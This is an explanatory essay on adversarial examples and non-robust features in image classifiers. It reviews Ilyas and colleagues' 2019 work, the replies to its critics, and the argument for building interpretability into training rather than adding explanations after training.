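# Building interpretability into training, and models that rely on features people cannot perceive

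## What is the argument for enforcing interpretability during training?

Interpretability research tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people, mostly by analyzing models after they have been trained to be accurate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that ordinary image-recognition models rely partly on patterns that predict the right answer but mean nothing to people. In a blog post of the same title, the MIT group argued that explaining such models after training therefore cannot fully succeed. People cannot fully understand an explanation that includes those patterns, but leaving them out misdescribes how the model decides. They concluded that "one needs to intervene at training time".

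Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had already designed models with interpretability built into training, because they found that existing methods for explaining models after training fell short on explicitness, faithfulness and stability. The MIT group added another reason, based on the data. If ordinary photographs contain predictive signals that people cannot use, and training rewards a model for using them, a better explanation tool cannot make those signals usable by people.

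### The basic terms

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. The software that sorts the photographs on a phone into dogs, cats and beaches contains one. Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier in terms of features, where a feature is any function that turns an input into a number. How furry an image is would count. With two possible labels, +1 and −1, the classifier weights its features, adds them up and answers with the sign of the total:

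C(x) = sign(b + Σ w_f · f(x))

Here x is the image, f(x) is the value of a feature, w_f is that feature's weight, and b is a constant. A neural network learns its own features, which in this framework are the activations of its second-to-last layer.

Standard training optimizes the classifier only to predict well on average. For the phone software, that means running it on many labelled photographs and adjusting its weights until it labels them correctly. The procedure doesn't check whether the software identifies a cat by its whiskers or by the weave of the sofa underneath.

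An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2017) pointed to an article with code that makes a classifier mistake a sports car for a toaster and a photograph of Sylvester Stallone for one of Keanu Reeves.

Such attacks are the basis for the distinction that carries the 2019 argument. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label y, that is, if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an adversary may alter every input within a fixed small budget, always choosing the change δ that hurts most:

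E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a set of replies to critics, gives a simple example of a robust feature, one that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An adversary who can change that value by at most 0.1 can lower the correlation only from 1 to 0.9, so the feature still distinguishes cats from dogs.

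A faint pixel pattern might have a strength of +0.02 in cat photographs and −0.02 in dog photographs. Rescaled to the same units, its values are also +1 and −1, and it predicts the label just as well. But an adversary who can shift the pattern's strength by 0.1 changes the rescaled value by 5, which turns a cat's +1 into −4. Training that rewards only correct labels does not favor the sturdy feature over the faint one.

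A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes it as a secondary procedure that approximates or summarises the model in terms people can interpret. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) gives the everyday example of a general practitioner who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks it, "Why do you think that?" The doctor wants to know what happened inside the model, but may get a rationalisation of the answer instead.

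Feature attribution is a kind of post-hoc explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For example, a spam filter might shade the words "prize" and "claim now" in red to show that they contributed to its decision. The name can mislead because the scores usually apply to pixels or words, which are not features in the 2019 paper's sense. The simplest version, the input gradient, measures how fast the output changes as each pixel or word changes.

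### Faithful and human-meaningful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model relies on. It is human-meaningful if a person can understand and use it. An explanation can have either property without the other.

The MIT group's blog post uses a fable to show how an explanation can be faithful but unintelligible to humans. On the planet Erm live the Nets, blind aliens whose social rank depends on sorting 32-by-32-pixel images into ten categories that mean nothing to them. They have names for the most predictive patterns, and one of these, the GAB, indicates a "4". A Net who justified an answer by pointing to a GAB would be giving its true reason, but a human would learn nothing from it, because to a human the image is plainly a 2 with some noise on it.

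Real methods have a milder form of this problem. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of Shapley values, which are defined exactly as a weighted average of each feature's marginal contributions across every possible subset of the features, but people who see them may just look at which numbers are largest. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) warns that a faithful explanation can lead users to misread a prediction if it is hard to understand.

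*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical system that explains a language model's answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use the system get better at their task because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, yet its explanations of what the model relied on are all false by construction.

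The example casts doubt on the most natural test of an explanation, which is whether it helps. Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness at all, since people who could recognise a true account of the model would not need the explanation. They consider a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

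*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can describe a picture correctly and still be unfaithful to the model. For example, "This is a dog because it has a snout and floppy ears" is unfaithful if the classifier relied on other features, even if the dog has both.

### The five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Models that come out of standard training rely in part on features people cannot perceive.
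2. A faithful explanation shows what the model relies on.
3. A human-meaningful explanation shows only what people can grasp.
4. So no explanation of such a model is both faithful and human-meaningful.
5. So anyone who wants explanations that are both must change the training.

Researchers often make explanations easier to read by adding assumptions about what an explanation should look like, for instance by averaging the noise out of an input gradient. Ilyas and colleagues object that this hides features that are predictive and as useful to a standard model as any others. A heat map may look cleaner because it leaves out part of what the model used.

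The remedy they have in mind is to encode "human priors" in the training process, and their main example is adversarial training. Standard training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an adversary can cause within the budget:

E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each image and trains the model on the result. A feature that the adversary can flip no longer lowers the loss, so training discourages the model from relying on it. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) independently treats this method as a way to get more explainable models. A revised version quotes the MIT group's claim and interprets it to mean that good explanations may require intervening in the training procedure.

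A more recent form of the argument does not rely on imperceptible features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper by the company Guide Labs about its own model, notes that standard training rewards only prediction, so nothing in it requires a model to develop internal parts that correspond to ideas people have, or makes the question "what if this word were absent?" well defined. Post-hoc tools assume that some such structure exists and try to recover it. This version of the argument does not depend on the evidence about images, but it also claims less, since Guide Labs concedes that each post-hoc method can in principle succeed and objects that nothing guarantees it will.

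### Where each step can be disputed

Steps 2 and 3 are close to definitions, so the argument depends mostly on whether step 1 is true. To support step 1, Ilyas and colleagues report training a classifier on images in which only imperceptible perturbations pointed to the right label. It still classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly when choosing among ten labels. Adversarial examples made for one model also tend to fool others. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that unrelated, hastily written programs would be unlikely to share the same bug.

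Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, nevertheless constructed adversarial examples that come from flaws in the classifier and reflect nothing in the data. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result but reply that they never thought useful features were the only source of adversarial examples. The five steps require only that models rely on some features of this kind.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) pose a more awkward challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They note that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, and propose that superposition causes them. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and an attacker can change one by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it. On this account, the strange perturbations are "interfering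 combinations of genuinely useful circuits". If so, an unreadable pattern might be a combination of readable ones, and a tool that separated them in a finished model could satisfy both demands without retraining. That inference goes beyond what Gorton and Lewis tested. Their evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability comes from toy models, because they could not vary superposition directly in a real one.

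The 2019 case that people truly cannot perceive the features is weak. The paper's abstract calls non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but incomprehensibility does not follow from brittleness. A feature is brittle if pixel changes within a mathematical budget can disrupt it, and people may still be able to understand such a feature. A hairline fracture on an X-ray is faint, and a small change to the image might erase it, yet a radiologist can read it. The blog post argues that people presumably rely on robust features alone, since the permitted changes do not affect how they classify images, but this is an expectation and not a finding about human vision. Step 3 has a related weakness, because what a person can grasp is not fixed. Magnification, a good description or training may help people see a pattern that nobody notices unaided.

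Step 4 requires faithfulness to be all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg think no method can meet that standard, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will depart from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same view. Researchers have not settled how to measure the degree of faithfulness. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

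If faithfulness can be partial, an explanation can acknowledge that a model uses unreadable features without displaying them, so showing and hiding are not the only options. Guide Labs, for example, require an explanation to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, to cover at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and to report whatever is left over. If nine tenths of a classifier's score for "cat" comes from features a person can name, an explanation could name them and add that one tenth remains unexplained.

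That is a way out of step 4, but how much it helps depends on how large the remainder is and whether it determines the outcome. Standard image classifiers give some cause for worry. The one that Ilyas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs, scored 95.25% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack at the larger of the two budgets they tested. If the attacks work by flipping non-robust features, those features can outweigh everything else the model uses. But they don't necessarily do so on an ordinary photograph, where nobody has pushed them to extremes.

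Step 5 needs a further premise, that changing training achieves what post-hoc methods cannot. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers encouraging but very limited evidence for this. Elimadi trained small networks to reconstruct 100 artificial features from 20 internal dimensions. Thirty of the features were strong and 70 were weak, to stand in for robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. But the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, which makes the exact split less striking, and the networks did not classify anything. Elimadi leaves open whether the effect makes real models easier to interpret.

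Enforcing interpretability may also produce uneven results. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often yields more interpretable features for images, but in other kinds of data robust features need not match patterns people perceive, and the training can even make explanations less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting any model as "inherently interpretable" on its designer's word. Researchers made that claim about attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words above others, until later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

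Changing the training also has drawbacks. In the MIT group's own CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversarially trained classifier scored 90.83% on unaltered images, more than four percentage points below the standard one, as expected of a model that has given up predictive signals. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that built-in constraints can complicate optimisation and raise training costs. The same survey treats the two approaches as complementary, because post-hoc tools can check whether a model designed to be interpretable is so, and design constraints can make post-hoc analysis more faithful. The blog post allows for this combination, since it objects to "resorting only to post-training processing".

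## How can a pattern predict the label and mean nothing to a person?

The argument for changing the training depends on photographs containing patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. Such patterns can exist because a signal can be spread so thinly across an image that no single part reveals it, while a computer can recover the label by adding up all the parts. Ilyas and colleagues defined the idea precisely, then tried to separate the robust patterns from the fragile ones in real photographs.

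### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a classifier that tells cats (y = +1) from dogs (y = −1). Before comparing features, Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each one so that over all images its average is 0 and the average of its square is 1. Without that step, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. They then call a feature f ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

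where E stands for the average over all images x and their labels y. After the scaling this average cannot exceed 1, and only a feature that always equals the label reaches it. A feature that is high for dogs and low for cats is just as helpful, since a classifier can flip its sign.

A robust feature must also keep an average of at least some γ > 0 after the worst allowed change to every image, as in the earlier formula. A useful, non-robust feature has an average of at least some ρ clearly above zero on unchanged images. The worst allowed changes push that average below zero, so on balance the feature then points to the wrong label.

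For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the largest allowed change usually had size 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A 32-by-32 colour photograph has 3,072 values. An adversary who spread the largest allowed change evenly would alter each value by 0.009, or about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

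Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what makes a feature fragile in the simplest case, where the feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. If the adversary has a budget of ε,

usefulness under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / s

where ‖a‖ is the overall size of the weights and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, a measure of how much it varies from one photograph to the next. When s is small, a small deliberate change swamps the natural variation. For the faint pixel pattern described earlier, with strengths of +0.02 and −0.02 and weights of size 1, s is 0.02, so a budget of 0.1 takes away 0.1/0.02 = 5.

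### Why standard training treats them alike

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is the negative of the average agreement between the label and the classifier's weighted total:

−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

The right-hand side follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each feature affects the loss only through its weight and its usefulness, E[ y · f(x) ]. If a robust feature and a non-robust one both have a usefulness of 0.3, swapping their weights doesn't change the loss. Giving some weight to any useful feature can also lower the loss, however fragile the feature is.

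The losses used in practice are more complicated and also depend on how features overlap. But they too average over unaltered images, so they lack the term that adversarial training adds for how a feature would change if someone altered the image.

### An example with 10,000 weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a classification task in which all of this can be calculated. The version below replaces the paper's symbols with numbers.

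Each input has one visible feature, which equals the label y 95% of the time and -y the other 5%. For cats and dogs, this might be the shape of the ears. Each input also has 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.02 · y and variance 1.

A single weak feature barely predicts the label, since its sign is right only 50.8% of the time. When all 10,000 are added together, their means add up to 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 times the label. Their variances add up to 10,000, so the standard deviation of the sum is only 100. The sum's mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, and the sum's sign is right 97.7% of the time, more often than the visible feature.

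An adversary could shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. The mean of each would move from 0.02 · y to −0.02 · y, and the mean of their sum from 200 · y to −200 · y, so the sum's sign would match the label only 2.3% of the time. The shift is one twenty-fifth of a weak feature's standard deviation, so nobody inspecting one feature would notice it. The same shift would reduce the visible feature's magnitude from 1 to 0.96 at worst, so its sign would stay the same and still match the label 95% of the time.

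The most accurate possible classifier for unaltered inputs combines the visible feature with the weak ones. It is right about 99.2% of the time on those inputs, but less than 10% of the time under this attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no training method can avoid this, because the limit applies to every classifier on this task. After the attack, a cat's weak features look exactly like a dog's, while its ears usually still look like a cat's. Such a cat is indistinguishable from an unaltered dog with cat-like ears. Those dogs are rare, but a very accurate classifier must label most of them correctly, and it then mislabels the attacked cats that look the same. Attacked animals with correct ears outnumber unaltered ones with misleading ears by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. So a classifier that errs on a fraction δ of unaltered inputs can be right on at most 19δ of the attacked ones. If its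 ordinary accuracy is 99%, its accuracy under attack is at most 19%, and if its ordinary accuracy is 96%, the limit is 76%.

Adversarial training prevents most of this loss of accuracy under attack by making the classifier stop relying on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak features are about twice as strong as in the example, standard training of a common type of linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and under 1% on attacked ones. Adversarial training of the same classifier gives 95% on both, the same accuracy as using the visible feature alone.

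The same behaviour appeared in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple linear classifiers handle well. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Training a standard classifier on only the well-correlated pixels also made it robust, without adversarial training. Goh tried a similar construction on the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. None of the basic linear patterns in those images was both useful and non-robust, but the sum of many non-robust, nearly useless patterns was both.

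The 10,000-feature example shows how a reliable signal could have no visible part. It assumes, without testing human eyesight, that people do not add up thousands of faint clues the way a classifier does. The changes it allows are small by a numerical standard.

### Separating the features in real photographs

Nobody can list the features in real photographs and delete them one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained classifiers to choose which features to keep. They built four kinds of training set, trained new networks on them with standard methods, and tested those networks on ordinary photographs. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and crab.

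They made the robust dataset for CIFAR-10 in four steps.

1. They trained a classifier adversarially, to discourage it from using non-robust features.
2. For each training photograph x, they recorded the activations of that classifier's second-to-last layer, g(x). These are the values of the features it used.
3. They picked another training photograph at random, whatever its label, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
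4. They stored the adjusted photograph with the label of x.

In symbols, step 3 looks for the image x_r that minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖. The search starts from a random photograph so that the other features in the result are unrelated to the label of x. If the starting photograph shows a truck and x shows a frog, the fragile truck patterns left in the result don't reliably predict the label "frog", because the search for the next frog starts from a different random photograph. This works only if adjusting the pixels doesn't change those other features, which Ilyas and colleagues assume and cannot check directly.

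The non-robust dataset came from the same steps, but with a standard classifier in step 1. The networks scored as follows on CIFAR-10, with attacks at two strengths.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
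| Standard, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on the non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset saw no adversarial examples during training, yet it withstood the weaker attack on nearly half of the test photographs. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered that score by no more than 2%. This result rules out the idea that standard training makes classifiers vulnerable whatever the data. Engstrom and colleagues write in their replies to critics that the robust dataset is a counterexample to any claim that a single factor, such as a type of network or an optimisation method, always leads to adversarial examples.

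Still, 48% is well below the adversarially trained classifier's 82%. Part of the gap is due to overfitting. Under the weaker attack, a network trained this way scored 77.33% on its own training images and 62.49% on new images processed the same way. It scored only 48.27% on ordinary photographs, so the processed images also differ from real ones in ways that affect accuracy.

The non-robust dataset serves as a control. The network trained on it was not robust, so steps 2 to 4 do not make networks robust by themselves. The results were the same when the new network and the classifier used in step 1 had different architectures, so copying the classifier's weights does not explain them.

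The images in this control dataset mostly resemble the random starting photographs, so many of the labels look wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. This suggests that a network can learn from patterns that mean nothing to a person, but it does not isolate the non-robust features, because a standard classifier also uses some robust features and step 3 copies both. Starting from random noise instead of photographs lowered accuracy to 45.60%, perhaps because the resulting images were too unlike real ones.

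### Photographs with the wrong labels

The two relabelled datasets go further, because in them the visible content gives a learner little or no honest help. To make the random version, Ilyas and colleagues took each photograph x and picked a target class t at random. They then searched for a tiny change that would make a standard classifier answer t:

x_adv = the x′ with the lowest loss for label t, among all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

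They stored the altered photograph under the label t. A typical entry looks like an ordinary dog but is labeled "cat", so the labels look random to a person. If the tiny changes are meaningless, a network trained on this collection should do no better than guessing on unaltered photographs, which would be 10% accuracy for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

The deterministic version relabels each class as the next one on the list, and the last class as the first. If "dog" comes after "cat", every cat photograph is changed slightly towards "dog" and labelled "dog".

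| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All of these scores are for ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The random result counts against the view that these perturbations only exploit quirks of one classifier. Engstrom and colleagues describe a classifier that puts a large weight on a quantity irrelevant to real photographs. An adversary could fool it by slightly raising or lowering that quantity. A second network trained on the altered photographs would learn to rely on the same quantity and would fail on real photographs.

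However, robust features can still weakly predict the label in the random version. The robust feature in the earlier example equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can move it by 0.1. Among images with the random label "cat", half show cats, with a value of 1.1 after the change, and half show dogs, with −0.9, so the average is +0.1. For images with the label "dog", the average is −0.1. A learner can pick up this small difference in a visible feature and then classify real photographs well, because there the feature is +1 or −1. Some of the 63.3% might therefore come from features people can see, such as ears and tails.

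In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how large the leak might be. He trained a linear classifier on the random version, using only ten features that he could prove to be robust, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs. This is a lower bound on the leak, since a more powerful classifier might have scored higher.

In the deterministic version, the leak lowers the network's score. Every cat photograph has the label "dog", but the adversary can reduce its robust feature only from 1 to 0.9. The feature still strongly signals "cat", so a network that uses it will learn to call cats dogs and will get ordinary photographs wrong. Visible features therefore can't explain a good score here. When Goh repeated his measurement on this version, he got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. This is why the 43.7% is stronger evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower.

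Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether the network had learned from the visible content or the invisible patterns. On ordinary photographs, it gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, which would follow from the visible content, only 16.2% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations from an adversarially trained classifier, which should contain few non-robust features. The new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Without a strong invisible signal, it learned from the visible content, as a person would have.

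The same substitution in the random version lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 25.2%. That is still above chance and close to Goh's 23.5%, which fits the idea that visible features leak into the random version.

The researchers might also have tuned their training settings to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, so they tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of similar photographs. The deterministic version scored 44% there and the random version 55%.

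The deterministic experiment also helps with a flaw in the definitions. Goh pointed out that blending a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definitions of both useful and non-robust. If all non-robust features were blends like this, a classifier would depend only on visible patterns mixed with some noise. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition allows such blends but argue that the experiment excludes them as an explanation. An attack on a blended feature would flip only the useless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary photographs.

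These results show that small perturbations carry enough information to classify a good share of real photographs, but not how much a normally trained classifier depends on that information. In ordinary training data, the visible and invisible features agree, and a network may rely on each to a different degree than it does when they conflict. The ratio of 43.7% to 95.3% also does not mean that invisible features supply 46% of a standard classifier's accuracy, because either kind of feature can be enough to classify some of the same photographs correctly.

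### Why adversarial examples fool other models

Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others, even those with a different architecture and different training photographs. A straightforward explanation is that two networks trained on photographs of the same kinds of things are likely to learn similar non-robust features from the data, so a perturbation that flips those features will mislead both.

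In the 10,000-feature example, any classifier that standard training produces will give positive weight to most of the weak features, whichever samples it learned from. So an adversary who shifts all of those features by 0.04 does not need to know which classifier is the target.

To test the explanation, Ilyas and colleagues used a network called ResNet-50 to make a deterministic relabelled dataset. They trained five architectures on it: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself. They then measured each one's accuracy on ordinary photographs, which shows how readily that architecture picks up the non-robust features ResNet-50 uses. Separately, they trained the same five architectures on normal data and counted how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them.

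The architectures that learned more from the relabelled dataset were also easier to fool with transferred adversarial examples. Their test accuracies ranged from 25% to 50%, and the transfer rates from 60% to 100%. The pattern also appeared when a transfer counted as successful only if the second network gave the wrong answer the adversary had chosen. Examples that Nakkiran had designed not to transfer taught a new network almost nothing, which fits this trend.

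Five architectures is a small sample, and one of them is the source of the attacks. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might both learn better from its perturbations and misclassify the perturbed images more often, whether or not the shared features come from the photographs. Gorton and Lewis, for instance, attribute adversarial examples to superposition inside the network.

### Two ways of measuring distance

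Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes people choose to allow the adversary to make. Ilyas and colleagues studied this in a case simple enough for proofs. Two classes of points follow normal distributions with the same shape, centred at opposite positions μ and −μ. The classifier estimates the centres and the shape, then assigns a new point to the class in which it would be more probable.

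This classifier in effect measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. A doctor does something similar when reading a patient's chart. Body temperature differs by only a fraction of a degree among healthy people, so a rise of 2 degrees is informative. Weight varies much more, so a difference of 2 kilograms means very little. The adversary's budget is not adjusted for this variation, so a change of 2 counts the same in every direction. An adversary who may change any number on the chart by 2 will therefore change the temperature.

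The first theorem gives the extra loss that an adversary can cause a standard classifier. In terms of the variance σ_i of the data in each direction i, it comes to

extra loss = Σ [ (C · σ_i / (C · σ_i − 1))² − 1 ]

where C is a penalty that the adversary pays for larger changes, high enough that C · σ_i is above 1 in every direction. Take C = 1 and two directions whose variances add up to 4. If both variances are 2, the extra loss is 3 + 3 = 6. If they are 1.1 and 2.9, it is about 121, and nearly all of it comes from the narrow direction. For a fixed total variance the extra loss is smallest when the cloud is perfectly round, because then the data's distance and the adversary's distance agree up to scale. Vulnerability in this model is the mismatch between the two. The formula measures how improbable the attacked points become and not how many the classifier gets wrong, which also depends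 on how far apart the centres are.

Adversarial training in this model still finds the correct centres, but it learns a shape that is rounder than the real one, and increasingly so as the allowed perturbation grows. The classifier becomes less sensitive in the narrow directions, even though they help it on ordinary data. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial training imposes a human preference about which features to use. They call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because nothing in the data marks the narrow directions as illegitimate.

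Allowing different changes to the image would sort the features differently. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and smooth distortions as alternatives, and think the right set of changes depends on the application. Straight-line distance between pixel values is mathematically convenient, and people mostly can't see changes that are small by this measure, but it only roughly matches human perception.

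Imposing the preference does not always reduce accuracy. In the 10,000-feature task, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training misses it because a fragile feature also predicts the label. Adversarial training finds it by ignoring that feature. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a compatible result for its own theoretical models, where the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and is small if they contribute little to ordinary accuracy. The accuracy lost by removing them therefore depends on whether robust features can replace them, and the paper leaves open how to find such replacements.

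## Are these features real signals or faults of the model?

Networks can learn to recognise cats from changes to photographs that people cannot see, but this does not show what the changes are. They may carry a signal that is present in ordinary photographs but that people cannot interpret. The MIT group's argument depends on this possibility. Or they may exploit a fault in one network, or disturb many features at once that people can interpret. In the last two cases, better analysis of trained models might be enough, without building interpretability into training.

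### The 2019 exchange

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published in the online journal Distill, collects six comments on the MIT group's 2019 paper and the group's replies. The MIT group described two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples come from flaws such as overfitting, where a network fits accidents of its training photographs. A network without those flaws would resist attack. In World 2, attacks change features that help to classify ordinary photographs, so fixing the flaws would not be enough.

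Nakkiran argued that the same networks both use real signals and have faults. The standard attack shifts the pixels, step by step, in the direction that most lowers the network's loss for the wrong label. He suspected that this direction combines real information about that label with the effects of the network's faults. For example, an attack that makes a network label a dog as a plane might make the picture slightly bluer. That change would carry real information about planes, because they usually appear against the sky.

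To leave such information out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. He then searched for a change that made the target network answer "plane" while the other ten kept answering "dog". In symbols, the search minimises

L(f, x′, plane) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, dog)

where f is the target network and the f_i are the other ten. He also repeated the MIT group's deterministic experiment, in which every altered photograph carries the label of the next class on the list.

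| Result on CIFAR-10 | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the altered images gives the correct label | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images gives the shifted label | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the network they were designed for almost every time, but they hardly affected other networks and were not useful for training them. The network trained on these examples learned from their visible content, as a person would.

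His results for the standard attack are also weaker than the MIT group's. When he limited the change to each pixel instead of the overall change, the new network followed the visible content 40.4% of the time and the invisible patterns 23.7% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues reply that networks trained on their own deterministic dataset follow the invisible patterns more often. That is true of their experiment, but the result evidently depends on the attack.

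Nakkiran's second example has no fragile patterns in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little random noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A classifier that checks the brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give different answers to very similar images. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier.

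Step 1 of the argument is that standard models rely on features people cannot perceive. Vulnerability to tiny changes is not enough to show this. The network was as easy to attack as any image classifier, even though anyone can tell a black square from a white one.

Nakkiran also calls the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature there is another function that gives the same value on every real photograph but different values on slightly altered versions. That function counts as non-robust, although no one could tell it from the robust feature using real photographs alone. If a network's non-robust "cat" feature agreed with "has pointed ears" on every real photograph, an explanation that mentioned pointed ears would be right in all ordinary cases.

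The MIT group's replies list claims it did not intend to make. The group denies both that useful features are the only source of adversarial examples and that the dataset alone is to blame, since a photograph may contain a predictive but fragile pattern that only some architectures can learn. But it maintains that fixing bugs will not make adversarial examples go away.

Goh's conclusion was closer to that of Engstrom and colleagues. He found no leak of visible features in the deterministic version of their dataset, so he thought it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they built that version partly to prevent such leaks, but that the random version still shows that attacks alter features in the data.

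Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what either version proves. He trained a network on unaltered photographs whose labels were all wrong, and it could still classify ordinary test photographs. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen. A moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on such mistakes also learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it classify real photographs.

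On this reading, training on adversarial examples is a kind of distillation, in which a second network learns from the first network's answers. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description if it means passing on features, not weights, and note that only useful features would help the second network on real photographs.

They also reject a comparison with simpler models. Researchers can reconstruct a linear classifier from its answers on slightly more random points than it has weights, but a deep network has far more capacity. They cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers to random noise.

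The reply shows that the features are useful, but not that people can't understand them. Anyone can see a green background. The blue tint on Nakkiran's dog would be too faint to notice, but people would understand "blue, like the sky behind a plane" if a tool pointed it out. Another comment in the exchange more directly supports the idea that some signals are unreadable. It describes networks that classify photographs correctly from only the high-frequency component, the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people.

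### Does a real feature have to help other kinds of training?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning, which gives the network a label for every photograph. They tried three methods that train a network without labels. Contrastive learning trains it to match two altered copies of the same photograph. Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to photographs.

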